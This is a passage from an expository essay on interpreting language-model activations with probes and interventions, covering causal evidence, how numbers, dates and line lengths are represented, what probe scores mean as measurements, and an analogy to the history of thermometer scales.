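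Joshi and colleagues place these questions on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, where evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the next. They put claims of necessity on the rung above intervention, with counterfactual questions about a particular case, such as whether a model would have refused this request if one activation had been different. Patching shows that changing some component is enough to alter the output on average, but other components might do the same, and the behaviour might survive without any one of them. Their demand may be a little strict for neural networks, since we can rerun the same prompt with the component deleted, though the answer would still depend on what we put in its place and what we held fixed.

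A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That result depends largely on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and the study attributes the mismatch more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

The distinction also casts doubt on attempts to combine the two quantities. *Language Unalignability* (2026) subtracts a normalised intervention effect from a probe's accuracy above chance, so that a large positive difference indicates information the model can't use. The subtraction assumes that 0.1 of accuracy is equivalent to 0.1 of intervention effect. A stronger intervention would shrink the difference without any change in the model.

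### The damage interventions do

An intervention may also produce an activation unlike anything the model normally produces, and later layers may then behave strangely and compound the effect. In the restaurant example, steering moved the good review to (−1, −6), further from the origin than any of our reviews. Harding discusses swapping in the activation from a sentence that differs only in the target property, which guarantees an activation the model can produce. But such pairs are hard to construct for most properties, and the method assumes that the model represents the second sentence correctly.

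An intervention can also change more than its target. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied edits to the part of the activation that carries the language of a text. Some of these edits improved scores on multilingual maths problems, but mostly where the models had stopped answering in the language of the question. The edit with the highest accuracy produced fewer correct answers in that language than the unedited models did.

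Erasure has this problem whenever directions overlap. If we erase the food direction in Klein's restaurant reviews, a step that used to raise the service score by 1 raises it by only $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the food and service directions. This is between 0.31 and 0.58 for the overlaps Klein found. A worse answer about the service might then be mistaken for evidence that the model uses food sentiment. Harding adds that an activation with $d$ numbers can't keep more than $d$ properties apart in this way, and that nonlinear probes can sometimes recover what linear erasure methods, such as iterative nullspace projection, were supposed to delete.

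Canby and colleagues propose a way of measuring both faults in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target property as intended, and selectivity is how little it changes another property, both judged by separate validation probes. For a property whose probe gives probabilities $p$ before the intervention and $p'$ after it, selectivity is

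$$S = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{TV}}(p', p)}{m(p)},$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability and $m(p)$ is the largest value it could take. If a food probe moves from 70 and 30 per cent to 50 and 50, the distance is 0.2 out of a possible 0.7, so selectivity is 0.71.

Completeness and selectivity tend to trade off. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a more powerful intervention may remove the target more completely but also cause more collateral damage, which makes it hard to tell what changed the output. Canby and colleagues therefore combine completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$ into a reliability score, $2CS/(C+S)$. Doing nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is also 0. The trade-off doesn't always hold, however. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports an intervention method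 with perfect completeness that was also the most reliable of four in all but one of the paper's test suites.

All these scores rely on probes to determine what an intervention changed. If the validation probe for service partly reads food, an intervention on food will look like an incomplete intervention on service. Training several probes for each property, as Harding suggests, reduces this risk, but the probes could all share the same flaw if they learnt from the same data.

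### Standards for beliefs

Use is one of four conditions that *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets for an internal state to count as belief-like. The others are accuracy, coherence and uniformity, which roughly require that the state distinguish truths from falsehoods, that its values for related statements fit together logically, and that it work the same way across subjects.

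We can require a probe to be accurate and also to share the model's mistakes if we test its accuracy on questions the model reliably answers correctly. If the probe indicates a belief that Paris is in Germany, but the model answers every question about Paris correctly, we have reason to doubt the probe. A false reading may still correctly reflect the model's belief when the model consistently gets the question wrong.

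If a probe's scores are coherent probabilities, the scores for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, as 0.8 and 0.2 do. Squaring these scores keeps their order but turns them into 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to 0.68. So a probe that preserves only order couldn't show that the model's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. It could still satisfy a weaker requirement, that when one statement scores higher than another, its negation scores lower than the other's negation.

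Herrmann and Levinstein stress that none of the conditions is enough on its own. A direction can be accurate about geography but useless for chemistry, and a model can use an internal state that is nothing like a belief.

### Barometers

Not every probe needs evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, which is enough for a sailor who only wants to know whether a storm is coming. In the notation above, $p(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle low})$ is high, but $p(\text{storm} \mid \text{do}(\text{needle} := \text{low}))$ is just the usual probability of a storm, because pushing the needle down doesn't affect the weather.

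A monitor can likewise work whether or not the model uses what the probe reads. If the probe's score reliably rises before the model makes an error, developers can withhold the answer, but they need a sensible threshold for doing so. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which predicts errors from activations, notes that a detector's practical value depends on its thresholds, calibration and the cost of running it, as well as its AUROC.

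People who use a probe also need its correlation with the measured quantity to be stable, which is harder to establish. A barometer's reading falls when it is carried up a mountain, even in fine weather. Someone who knows that it responds to air pressure can correct for the altitude, but someone who has only noticed that low readings precede storms will expect a storm at the summit. Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument against a purely pragmatic approach to interpretability, which judges methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks. Success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would fit the test but fail elsewhere. Evidence that the model uses the information can help because it gives a reason for the correlation, but it doesn't guarantee that the correlation will hold on new inputs or after further training.

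To show that a probe measures a model's confidence, we need evidence that the state it reads affects the model's behavior as confidence would, for example by making the model hedge when that state is low. Predicting errors is not enough, because the difficulty of a question also predicts them. A probe that reads difficulty could be an excellent error monitor even if difficulty had no influence on how sure the model was.

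A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the direction it reads. A barometer doesn't affect the weather, but it measures air pressure, which does. Likewise, a probe could measure confidence accurately through a by-product that later layers ignore. Erasing the by-product would then have no effect on the output, which would be evidence against calling that direction the model's representation of confidence, but not against the measurement. A better test of the measurement would be to change the model's confidence in some other way, such as by giving it stronger evidence for its answer, and check that both its hedging and the probe score change accordingly.

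## Numbers and dates, where the true magnitude is known

We can look up when Karl Popper was born, but not how confident a model was on a given occasion. With numbers and dates, we can therefore check whether a probe gets the order, the gaps and the exact values right, and how far success at one carries over to the others.

### Moving a birth year along a direction

Heinzerling and Inui define a monotonic representation by comparing the activations for three entities, such as three people. Suppose person $h$ was born after $i$, and $i$ after $j$. There must then be one direction $u$, the same for everybody, and positive numbers $\alpha$ such that

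$$x_h - x_j = \alpha_{hj}\,u, \qquad x_i - x_j = \alpha_{ij}\,u, \qquad \alpha_{hj} > \alpha_{ij}.$$

People born later must lie further along the direction, but the definition doesn't specify how much further. If three people were born in 1900, 1910 and 1950, the second and third could lie 1 and 5 units beyond the first, in proportion to the years between their births, but they could also lie 1 and 500 units beyond it.

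Taken literally, the definition implies that the activations for any two people differ only along the birth-year direction. No useful model could satisfy this, because it must also distinguish people in many other ways. In practice, Heinzerling and Inui tested whether pushing an activation further along a direction makes the model give a higher number.

To find candidate directions, Heinzerling and Inui applied partial least squares to Llama 2 13B's activations and its answers about 1,000 well-known people or places per property. Seven directions predicted the model's birth-year answers with an $R^2$ of 0.91. The best $R^2$ was at least 0.79 for death year, population, latitude and longitude, but only 0.43 for elevation. Although a year is a single number and needs only one dimension, it took two or three directions to reach even 80 per cent of the best $R^2$. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes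 for places and dates used the directions of greatest variance, chosen without looking at the labels. According to Heinzerling and Inui, that method needs 50 to 100 directions.

Heinzerling and Inui then moved activations along one direction at a time, over the range found in the data, and recorded the model's answers. The table shows the model's answers for Popper's birth year as activations moved along the first direction, where 1 and −1 are the largest shifts.

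| Push | Birth year given |
|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 1941 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1932 |
| 0.3 | 1929 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1902 (correct) |
| −0.1 | 1887 |
| −0.2 | 1882 |
| −0.3 | 1883 |
| −0.4 to −0.7 | 1619 |
| −0.8 | 1888 |
| −0.9 to −1.0 | 1815 |

The Spearman correlation between push and answer is 0.91. But the answer often doesn't move, and between pushes of −0.3 and −0.4 it drops by 264 years. Pushing further down brings it back up to 1888, so even the order fails there. The correlation was 0.98 for the fifth direction and 0.39 for the sixth.

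The population of Zittau, a town in Germany, is a more extreme case. Without a push, the model gave 40,000. A push of 0.1 changed this to 10 million, a push of 0.2 to 1.3 billion, and a push of 0.5 to 7.5 billion, where it stayed. In the other direction, the largest push lowered the answer only to 12,000. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model jumped to figures common in its training data, such as the populations of China and the Earth.

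For Zittau the Spearman correlation is 0.98, higher than for Popper. The correlation would be the same if the three larger answers had been 45,000, 50,000 and 60,000. A researcher may conclude that a bigger push along this direction generally makes the model give a bigger population, but can't infer from the size of the push how much bigger it will be.

Better decoding also didn't mean more orderly steering. Averaged over 100 new entities, the correlation between the push and the model's answer was 0.88 for elevation, which had the worst regression fit, but only 0.65 for population, which had a good fit. The directions weren't very specific. Pushing along a birth-year direction also moved the model's answer about the person's death year, with a correlation of 0.68. That may be reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average effect on other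 properties was 0.53, close to the 0.65 for the intended ones. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model partly uses a shared direction for small and large numbers, which it turns into a year or a population depending on the question.

### Lines, logarithms and circles

Researchers' conclusions about how language models represent plain numbers appear incompatible. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) report a compressed scale like the one psychologists attribute to people, on which the step from 10 to 100 is about as large as the step from 100 to 1,000. They gave models short prompts containing numbers close to powers of ten, then used two methods to reduce each activation to a single coordinate. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' true values, while partial least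 squares uses those values to choose its direction.

To measure spacing, they estimated the factor by which the gaps between successive powers of ten grow. The true gaps (90, 900, 9,000 and so on) grow by a factor of 10. On a logarithmic scale the gaps are equal, so the factor is 1.

| Model | Spearman, PCA | Gap factor, PCA | Spearman, least squares | Gap factor, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
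| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 |

PCA and the supervised method both put Mistral's numbers in nearly the right order. But one spaces them almost exactly logarithmically, while the other, by a very uncertain estimate, spaces them more widely than the numbers themselves. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA more because the supervised method biases its direction towards the values it has to predict. This is a good reason to distrust the spacing of a supervised probe. But PCA also picks one direction out of thousands, and in these models that direction accounted for between 31 and 60 per cent of the variation, so neither method measures the spacing in the model as a whole.

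The length of a written number is a possible confound, because the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the number. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran a control with random strings of letters of matching lengths. In Llama 2 7B, PCA ordered these strings much less well than the numbers, with a correlation of 0.45. But in Mistral 7B the correlation reached 0.89, so much of the apparent number line in that model could reflect length.

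In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, because the numbers had between 2 and 10 digits and fitting them directly could give erroneous results. "Linearly" in the title therefore refers to the probe's fit to these logarithms. Such a fit is what one would expect if the model represented numbers on a compressed scale, so the two papers' findings conflict much less than their titles suggest.

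The probes' predictions correlated very highly with the true logarithms, but at every layer they were within 1 per cent of the number itself less than half the time. The logarithms run from about 3 to 33, so even a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.999 would typically miss the logarithm by 0.27. Since $2^{0.27} \approx 1.2$, its estimate of the number would be about 20 per cent out. An error of that size hardly matters for ranking numbers of different lengths, but it makes the estimates useless for addition.

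Zhu and colleagues also pushed Mistral 7B's activations along the probe's direction, which made the model give a larger sum in up to 73 per cent of cases. This again tests only order. The model processes numbers one digit at a time, and at the 3 in 1234 a probe can recover the value so far, 123. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the activation at that position with one from 9999, and the model calculated as if the number were 1294. It used only the digit, although the probe could recover the longer number there.

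Models' errors also suggest that they represent numbers as digits rather than as approximate amounts. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers and found that most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the model worked with approximate amounts, we would expect most of its errors to be small. They also asked it which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in a single digit. It got 6 per cent of the pairs wrong when they differed in the units digit and 8 per cent when they differed in the hundreds digit, even though the numbers in the second case are much further apart.

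Levy and Geva therefore looked for each digit on a circle of its own. Their probe for a digit $t$ returns two numbers, trained to match

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right),$$

and the angle of this point gives the digit. On numbers up to 2,000 that they had kept out of the training data, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91 per cent of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent for Mistral 7B. A single circle for the whole number succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

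### Exact values without an ordered direction

A linear probe score based on one of these circles can't preserve the order of the digits. Projecting the circle onto any direction gives a score of the form $A\cos(36^\circ t - \varphi)$, where $t$ is the digit and $\varphi$ depends on the direction. The angle increases by 324° as $t$ goes from 0 to 9, but a cosine can rise for at most 180° before falling, so the score must fall somewhere. Adding circles for the tens and hundreds doesn't help, because numbers such as 120 to 129 have the same tens and hundreds digits. Only the units circle can separate them, and no projection of it puts them in order.

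The two coordinates of each circle nevertheless determine its digit exactly, so six coordinates are enough for any three-digit number. But distance along the circles has little to do with numerical difference. If every circle has a radius of 1, we get the following distances.

| Numbers | Difference | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| 120 and 121 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 120 and 129 | 9 | 0.62 |
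| 120 and 220 | 100 | 0.62 |
| 120 and 125 | 5 | 2.00 |

A small disturbance would be as likely to turn 120 into 220 as into 121, which fits the errors in addition.

A helix combines a circle with a straight line, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported something like this for numbers in a pretrained model. Unlike a circle, a helix has a direction that preserves order, along its axis, but position along the axis may be too noisy to give exact values. For example, if that position only narrows a number to between 371 and 379, and a circle shows that the last digit is 5, the number is 375. This would explain how linear probes can rank numbers well but fail to recover their exact values, while a probe that also reads the circle recovers them.

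Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that uses waves of many periods instead of a circle for each digit. It computes the expected wave pattern for each number from 0 to 999, then picks the number whose pattern best matches the activation. They tested it on embeddings, the fixed vectors with which a model starts processing each token. Each number has only one embedding, so the probe had to identify numbers it had never seen in training. It did so almost perfectly in most of the models and always beat probes that read the value, or its logarithm, off a straight line. It scored 0 on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers.

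The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly follow the wave pattern. It got only 0.05 per cent of the additions wrong, so a model can evidently do arithmetic well without that pattern.

In a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the method to numbers in ordinary text and to later layers, where the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate in most cases. Probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts did badly on ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues moved its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. At the best layer and strength they tried, this corrected up to 30 per cent of the multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of the division errors.

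Levy and Geva's intervention worked less reliably. They flipped a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add or subtract 5, and asked the model to add 0 to the number. The model returned exactly the intended number 10 to 15 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent for a random replacement, and roughly half the answers were close. They conclude that the circles affect the output but that the model may also represent the same number in other ways. If so, linear, logarithmic and circular probes could all be detecting representations that the model has.

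### Weber's law and a comparison of distances

Researchers can study spacing more directly by comparing distances between whole activations, without choosing a direction. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. The researcher lists the distances between all pairs of activations, lists the distances that some hypothesis predicts for the same pairs, and correlates the two lists, usually by rank. If models represent numbers on an evenly spaced line, 1 and 10 should be much closer together than 500 and 700. If the scale is logarithmic, the first pair should be much further apart than the second, because 10 is ten times 1 while 700 is only 1.4 times 500.

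In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) combined this method with techniques from the study of human perception. Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed share of the amount,

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} = k.$$

Someone with a Weber fraction $k$ of 0.2 can just tell 100 grams from 120, or 1,000 from 1,200. A logarithmic scale would account for this, because the distance between magnitudes $S$ and $(1+k)S$ is always $\log(1+k)$ on that scale. Cacioli ran four tests on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with preregistered hypotheses and criteria.

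In the first test, Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five simple sentences, averaged the activations for each number and computed the distances between all 325 pairs. For Llama, these distances had a rank correlation of .93 to .96 with distances on a logarithmic scale, and .51 to .69 with distances on a linear scale. The second range is well above zero because numbers such as 1 and 1,000 are far apart on both scales. The logarithmic scale also fit better in every layer of the upper half of both networks, as it did for durations from a second to a year and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

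In the second test, a behavioural one, the models had to say which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stood for the larger quantity. Llama was right 78.5 per cent of the time, and its accuracy rose from 75 to 89 per cent as the ratio between the quantities grew from 1.05 to 3. This gives a Weber fraction of 0.20, which is within the human range, but the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended on the difference between the numbers rather than their ratio. With durations and lengths, both models were right only 47 to 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

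The third test measured precision, which Cacioli defined as the inverse of the distance between the activations for neighbouring numbers in the set. Cacioli predicted that precision would fall as the numbers got larger, meaning that the activations for neighbouring numbers would lie further apart. It did in Llama, but not consistently in Mistral, so this hypothesis failed by the criterion set in advance, as did the one about behaviour. In the fourth test, Cacioli pushed activations along a direction for magnitude and observed how the probability of the model's answer changed. In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was relatively weak, this had about four times the effect of pushing in a random direction. In layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. The larger effect was only 2.8 percentage points.

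The direction for this test came from a linear probe with an $R^2$ of 1 at every layer. That fit shows nothing about the model, since a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 values perfectly even if someone shuffles them. The weights also aren't unique, because adding any vector perpendicular to the differences between the 26 averages leaves the fit unchanged, and such vectors fill 4,071 dimensions. Cacioli recognises the problem and reports that the main direction of variation in the activations also correlated with the logarithm of the number. This makes the probe's direction more plausible but doesn't rule out that layer 23 uses another direction that the intervention missed.

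Timing may also explain the mismatch between layers. When Zhu and colleagues replaced activations in Mistral 7B at the positions of the numbers, the sum changed a lot before layer 14 and very little after layer 20. By then, the model had moved the relevant information to the end of the prompt. Intervening on the numbers themselves at layer 23 would be too late to change the sum much, even if they were clearly arranged there.

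Cacioli interprets the failure on time and space as showing that a model can have a logarithmic arrangement without being able to use it. But the prompts mixed units, so the models had to compare, for example, 1 year with 200 days, and may have failed to convert between units. Cacioli had planned to rerun the test with a single unit if the models failed, but didn't. The units may also affect the distances. In Cacioli's own check, the activations for equal amounts in different units were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. Since people use seconds for short durations and days for long ones, activations that varied mainly with the unit would produce a roughly logarithmic pattern even if they contained little information about duration.

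The evidence for plain numbers is better, because Cacioli checked that neither the number of digits nor the frequency of the words accounted for most of the pattern. However, Cacioli didn't look for periodic structure, such as circles, because the plan was to do so only if the simple models fitted badly, and they didn't. The choice of numbers would have hidden much of this structure anyway. Apart from 15, every number in the set from 10 upwards ends in 0, so nearly all of them would sit at the same point on a circle representing the units digit. A logarithmic pattern among round numbers is therefore compatible with the same activations also encoding exact digits.

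Cacioli later repeated some of the tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and again found a logarithmic pattern, though a weaker one. The study is a preprint by a single author, and all its models have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Counting characters on a curve

In the experiments so far, researchers found an arrangement of numbers and then asked whether the model used it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, started instead from a task that a model does well. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, can predict where each line will break in text with a fixed line width. To do so, it has to track how many characters the current line contains, estimate how many are left and work out whether the next word will fit. We can count the characters, so we know the true value at every position.

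A linear probe on an early layer predicts this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the model represents the count along a twisted curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions account for 95 per cent of the variation between these averages. Ten learned features each respond to one stretch of the curve, such as counts between about 35 and 55, much as a place cell responds to one spot in a maze. The stretches get wider as the count increases, so the model distinguishes small counts more finely than large ones.

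Along the curve, activations for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts somewhat further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for even more distant counts are similar again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise. A separate direction for each of 150 counts would take up too much of the activation space, while on a single line neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbours distinct without using much space.

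Two interventions indicate that the model uses this part of its activations. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted it, predictions got much worse only where a line break came next. They also took a line with 42 characters and, in these six dimensions only, replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

The model also uses the curve to compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve. Some attention heads, the units that move information between positions, rotate one curve to line up with the other at a certain offset. Each of these heads responds strongly when the number of characters left on the line falls in a particular range, and together they give a fairly precise estimate. This comparison does not require reading the count off a straight line, the way the probe does.

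The probe is still good for measuring the count alone. If all counts up to 150 were equally common, an $R^2$ of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters, which is about as precise as the 150 separate logistic probes that Gurnee and colleagues also trained. But the probe's success does not show that the model's own scale is a line.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on freely available models and found similar curves in several, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but tested no interventions. A linear probe's fit to the count was only a rough guide to how well the model predicted line breaks. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.724 in Pythia 410M and 0.491 in Gemma 3 4B, although every Gemma 3 model in the comparison predicted line breaks at least as accurately as Pythia 410M.

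Some of the helix may come from PCA, which tends to turn any smoothly ordered series into waves about as long as the series itself. In T-Tech's stronger models, a full turn takes about 155 characters, almost the same as the test text's line width of 150. The interventions on Claude don't depend on the curves' exact shape, because they changed the six dimensions without assuming one.

Newer work examines whether the shape helps. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small model as it learns to break lines. Early in training, deleting the dimensions that hold the count has no effect, but they become more important as the curve forms. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) trains models towards a chosen arrangement. Training towards an ideal helix gave a slightly lower average line-breaking error (7.3 characters) than predicting the count directly (7.9)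 or training towards an evenly spaced line (8.4), but training on the task itself did much better (4.6).

Even when the true values are known, researchers have to decide which quantity to look for. At every point in a text, the position in the line, the line's width and the number of characters left all have a correct value. Gurnee and colleagues report that they made little progress when they first tried probes and interventions without examining the model's features. In hindsight, they had trained their probes on quantities the model does not represent cleanly.

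## When a probe score supports claims about magnitude

Suppose a restaurant chain's service probe gives one review a score of 2 and another a score of 4. Concluding that the second customer was twice as pleased with the service requires several assumptions about the probe, because we can't check the score against a direct count of the customer's pleasure. If the probe had counted characters in a line, we could check by counting them ourselves.

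| Assumption | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The score responds to the target quantity and to nothing else | the score is about the target at all |
| More of the quantity always gives a higher score, including between and beyond the training classes | which input has more (ordinal scale) |
| Equal steps in the score are equal steps in the quantity | how differences compare (interval scale) |
| A score of zero means none of the quantity | how many times more (ratio scale) |
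| Equal amounts get equal scores in every context, layer and model | the same comparisons across contexts, layers and models |

A service score that also contains food sentiment fails before any question of scale arises.

A probe trained on one-star and five-star reviews has only learnt to separate the two, and its labels don't place a three-star review in the middle. Its ordering of texts between or beyond the training classes therefore needs its own test. The order can also reverse on a different kind of text. Laubrock (2026) trained probes to distinguish AI-written from human-written German texts in *Represented but misread*. When probes trained on newspaper articles scored short chat messages, they tended to rank the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. For the Gemma 3 models, the typical result was equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.37.

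Now suppose that everything in the table holds except the assumption about zero. The score is then $s = aq + c$, where $q$ is the quantity, $a$ is positive and $c$ is unknown. When the score rises from 2 to 4, the quantity grows by a factor of

$$\frac{4 - c}{2 - c},$$

which is 2 if $c$ is 0, but 3 if $c$ is 1 and 1.5 if $c$ is −2. Celsius temperatures have the same problem. The Kelvin scale avoids it because its zero does mean none, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* classes it as a ratio scale.

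Researchers usually choose a probe's zero point for convenience. The difference-of-means probe for restaurant reviews gave review A a score of 1 and review B a score of 9, with zero halfway between the class averages. Without the constant that puts zero there, the same probe gives them scores of 10 and 18. B's score is therefore nine times A's with the constant and 1.8 times A's without it. Neither ratio measures how much more positive B is, because neither zero corresponds to an absence of positive feeling.

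### A misplaced zero

When a model has to answer YES or NO, it can rank inputs well but put the cutoff between the two answers in the wrong place. Its choice depends on the margin between the raw scores it gives the two words, $m = u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final activation and $u$ is the difference between the model's weights for the two words. The margin works like a linear probe whose direction comes from the model itself, and the model answers YES whenever $m$ is above zero.

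In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether the conclusions of 1,200 logical arguments followed. In half of the arguments, a single edit had made the conclusion invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was .500. Yet its margin for YES over NO ranked the valid conclusions above the invalid ones with an AUROC of .887. All the margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

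Replacing zero with a single fitted threshold raised accuracy to .810 on argument structures that Villuri and colleagues had not used for fitting. Platt scaling, which fits a slope as well as a threshold, did no better. This is what we should expect, since changing the slope doesn't move any case across the threshold. A linear probe on an earlier layer reached an AUROC of .964, so the margin had lost some of the ordering too, but the threshold did most of the damage. (Some of what the probe read was probably just the implausibility of the edited conclusions, because a probe on the same model reached .817 without seeing the premises.)

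The best threshold also depended on the wording of the question. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave an accuracy of .77 to .83 on phrasings with a similar offset, but only .63 to .75 where the offset differed by two standard deviations. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the average margin almost exactly to zero, raised accuracy to .819, and largely preserved the ranking. A margin of 3 can therefore be above the best threshold for one phrasing and below the best threshold for another.

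Even a well-placed threshold wouldn't justify claims about ratios here. It would mark the point where a conclusion is equally likely to be valid or invalid, but a conclusion with a margin of 4 wouldn't be twice as valid as one with a margin of 2.

Psychologists describe the same split as one between sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well a judge separates two classes, and bias is how readily the judge gives one answer rather than the other. Laubrock measures sensitivity by

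$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. An AUROC of .887 gives a $d'$ of 1.7, wherever the threshold is. In one of Laubrock's experiments, the prompt stated that either 20 or 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI. The change moved the models' thresholds by 1.19 standard deviations on average, but $d'$ by only 0.14, with no consistent direction.

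Changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking. After its training as an assistant, Qwen3 8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, so its answers leaned more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. Villuri and colleagues found a more extreme reversal when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. With the options in one order, a 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of .03.

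### The same score in two models

The base-rate experiment also gives a standard for the size of a unit. If a model's preference for "AI" over "human" were its log-odds that an AI wrote the text, probability theory would determine how far it should move when the stated share rises from 20 to 80 per cent:

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77.$$

Laubrock found shifts of 0.18 to 1.40 in base models, which are trained only to predict text. The shifts were between 3.67 and 10.93 in five of six versions with further training as assistants. Changing the wording to name the human share first reduced the shift in the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61.

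The assistants' preferences were more extreme in general, so their larger raw shifts don't show that they gave the base rate many times more weight. Among texts of the same class, the standard deviation of the preferences was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the assistants. Measured in these standard deviations, the shifts were 0.9 to 3.3 in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the assistants. The relative shift still grew in most model families, but much less than the raw shift did.

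### How thermometers got their numbers

We can at least imagine checking where a scale's zero is, or whether two models share a unit. It is harder to see how anyone could test whether equal steps in a score are equal steps in a quantity that nobody can observe separately. Physicists had this problem with temperature, and the philosopher Hasok Chang tells the story in a book from 2004. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives the problem in four steps:

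1. We want to measure a quantity $X$ that we can't observe directly, such as temperature.
2. We therefore infer it from something we can observe, $Y$, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. This requires a law, $X = f(Y)$.
4. To find or test the form of $f$, we would need to know the values of both $X$ and $Y$, but $X$ is what we are trying to measure.

The earliest instruments, called thermoscopes, avoided the problem because they only showed which of two things was hotter. To get numbers, instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked degrees by his own standard. Fixed points such as melting ice and boiling water solved this, provided they really were fixed, which also had to be checked, according to the NYU notes.

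Fixed points don't determine how to measure the temperatures between them. If we divide the distance between freezing and boiling into 100 equal parts on three thermometers filled with different liquids, their readings will differ between those two points.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three liquids put these temperatures in the same order. (A water thermometer fails to order temperatures correctly near freezing, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 °C.) But the temperature that reads as halfway between freezing and boiling depends on which liquid is used.

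In 1772 Jean-André De Luc compared thermometer liquids by mixing equal amounts of water at the two fixed points. He calculated that the mixture should be at 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. Using different theories of heat, John Dalton argued that the mixture must be hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy argued that it must be cooler.

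Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, set a weaker requirement that needed no theory of heat. This requirement, which he called comparability, was that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 °C and another read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that this made the air thermometer more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it correct. The NYU notes also point out that Regnault did not establish that air expands in proportion to temperature.

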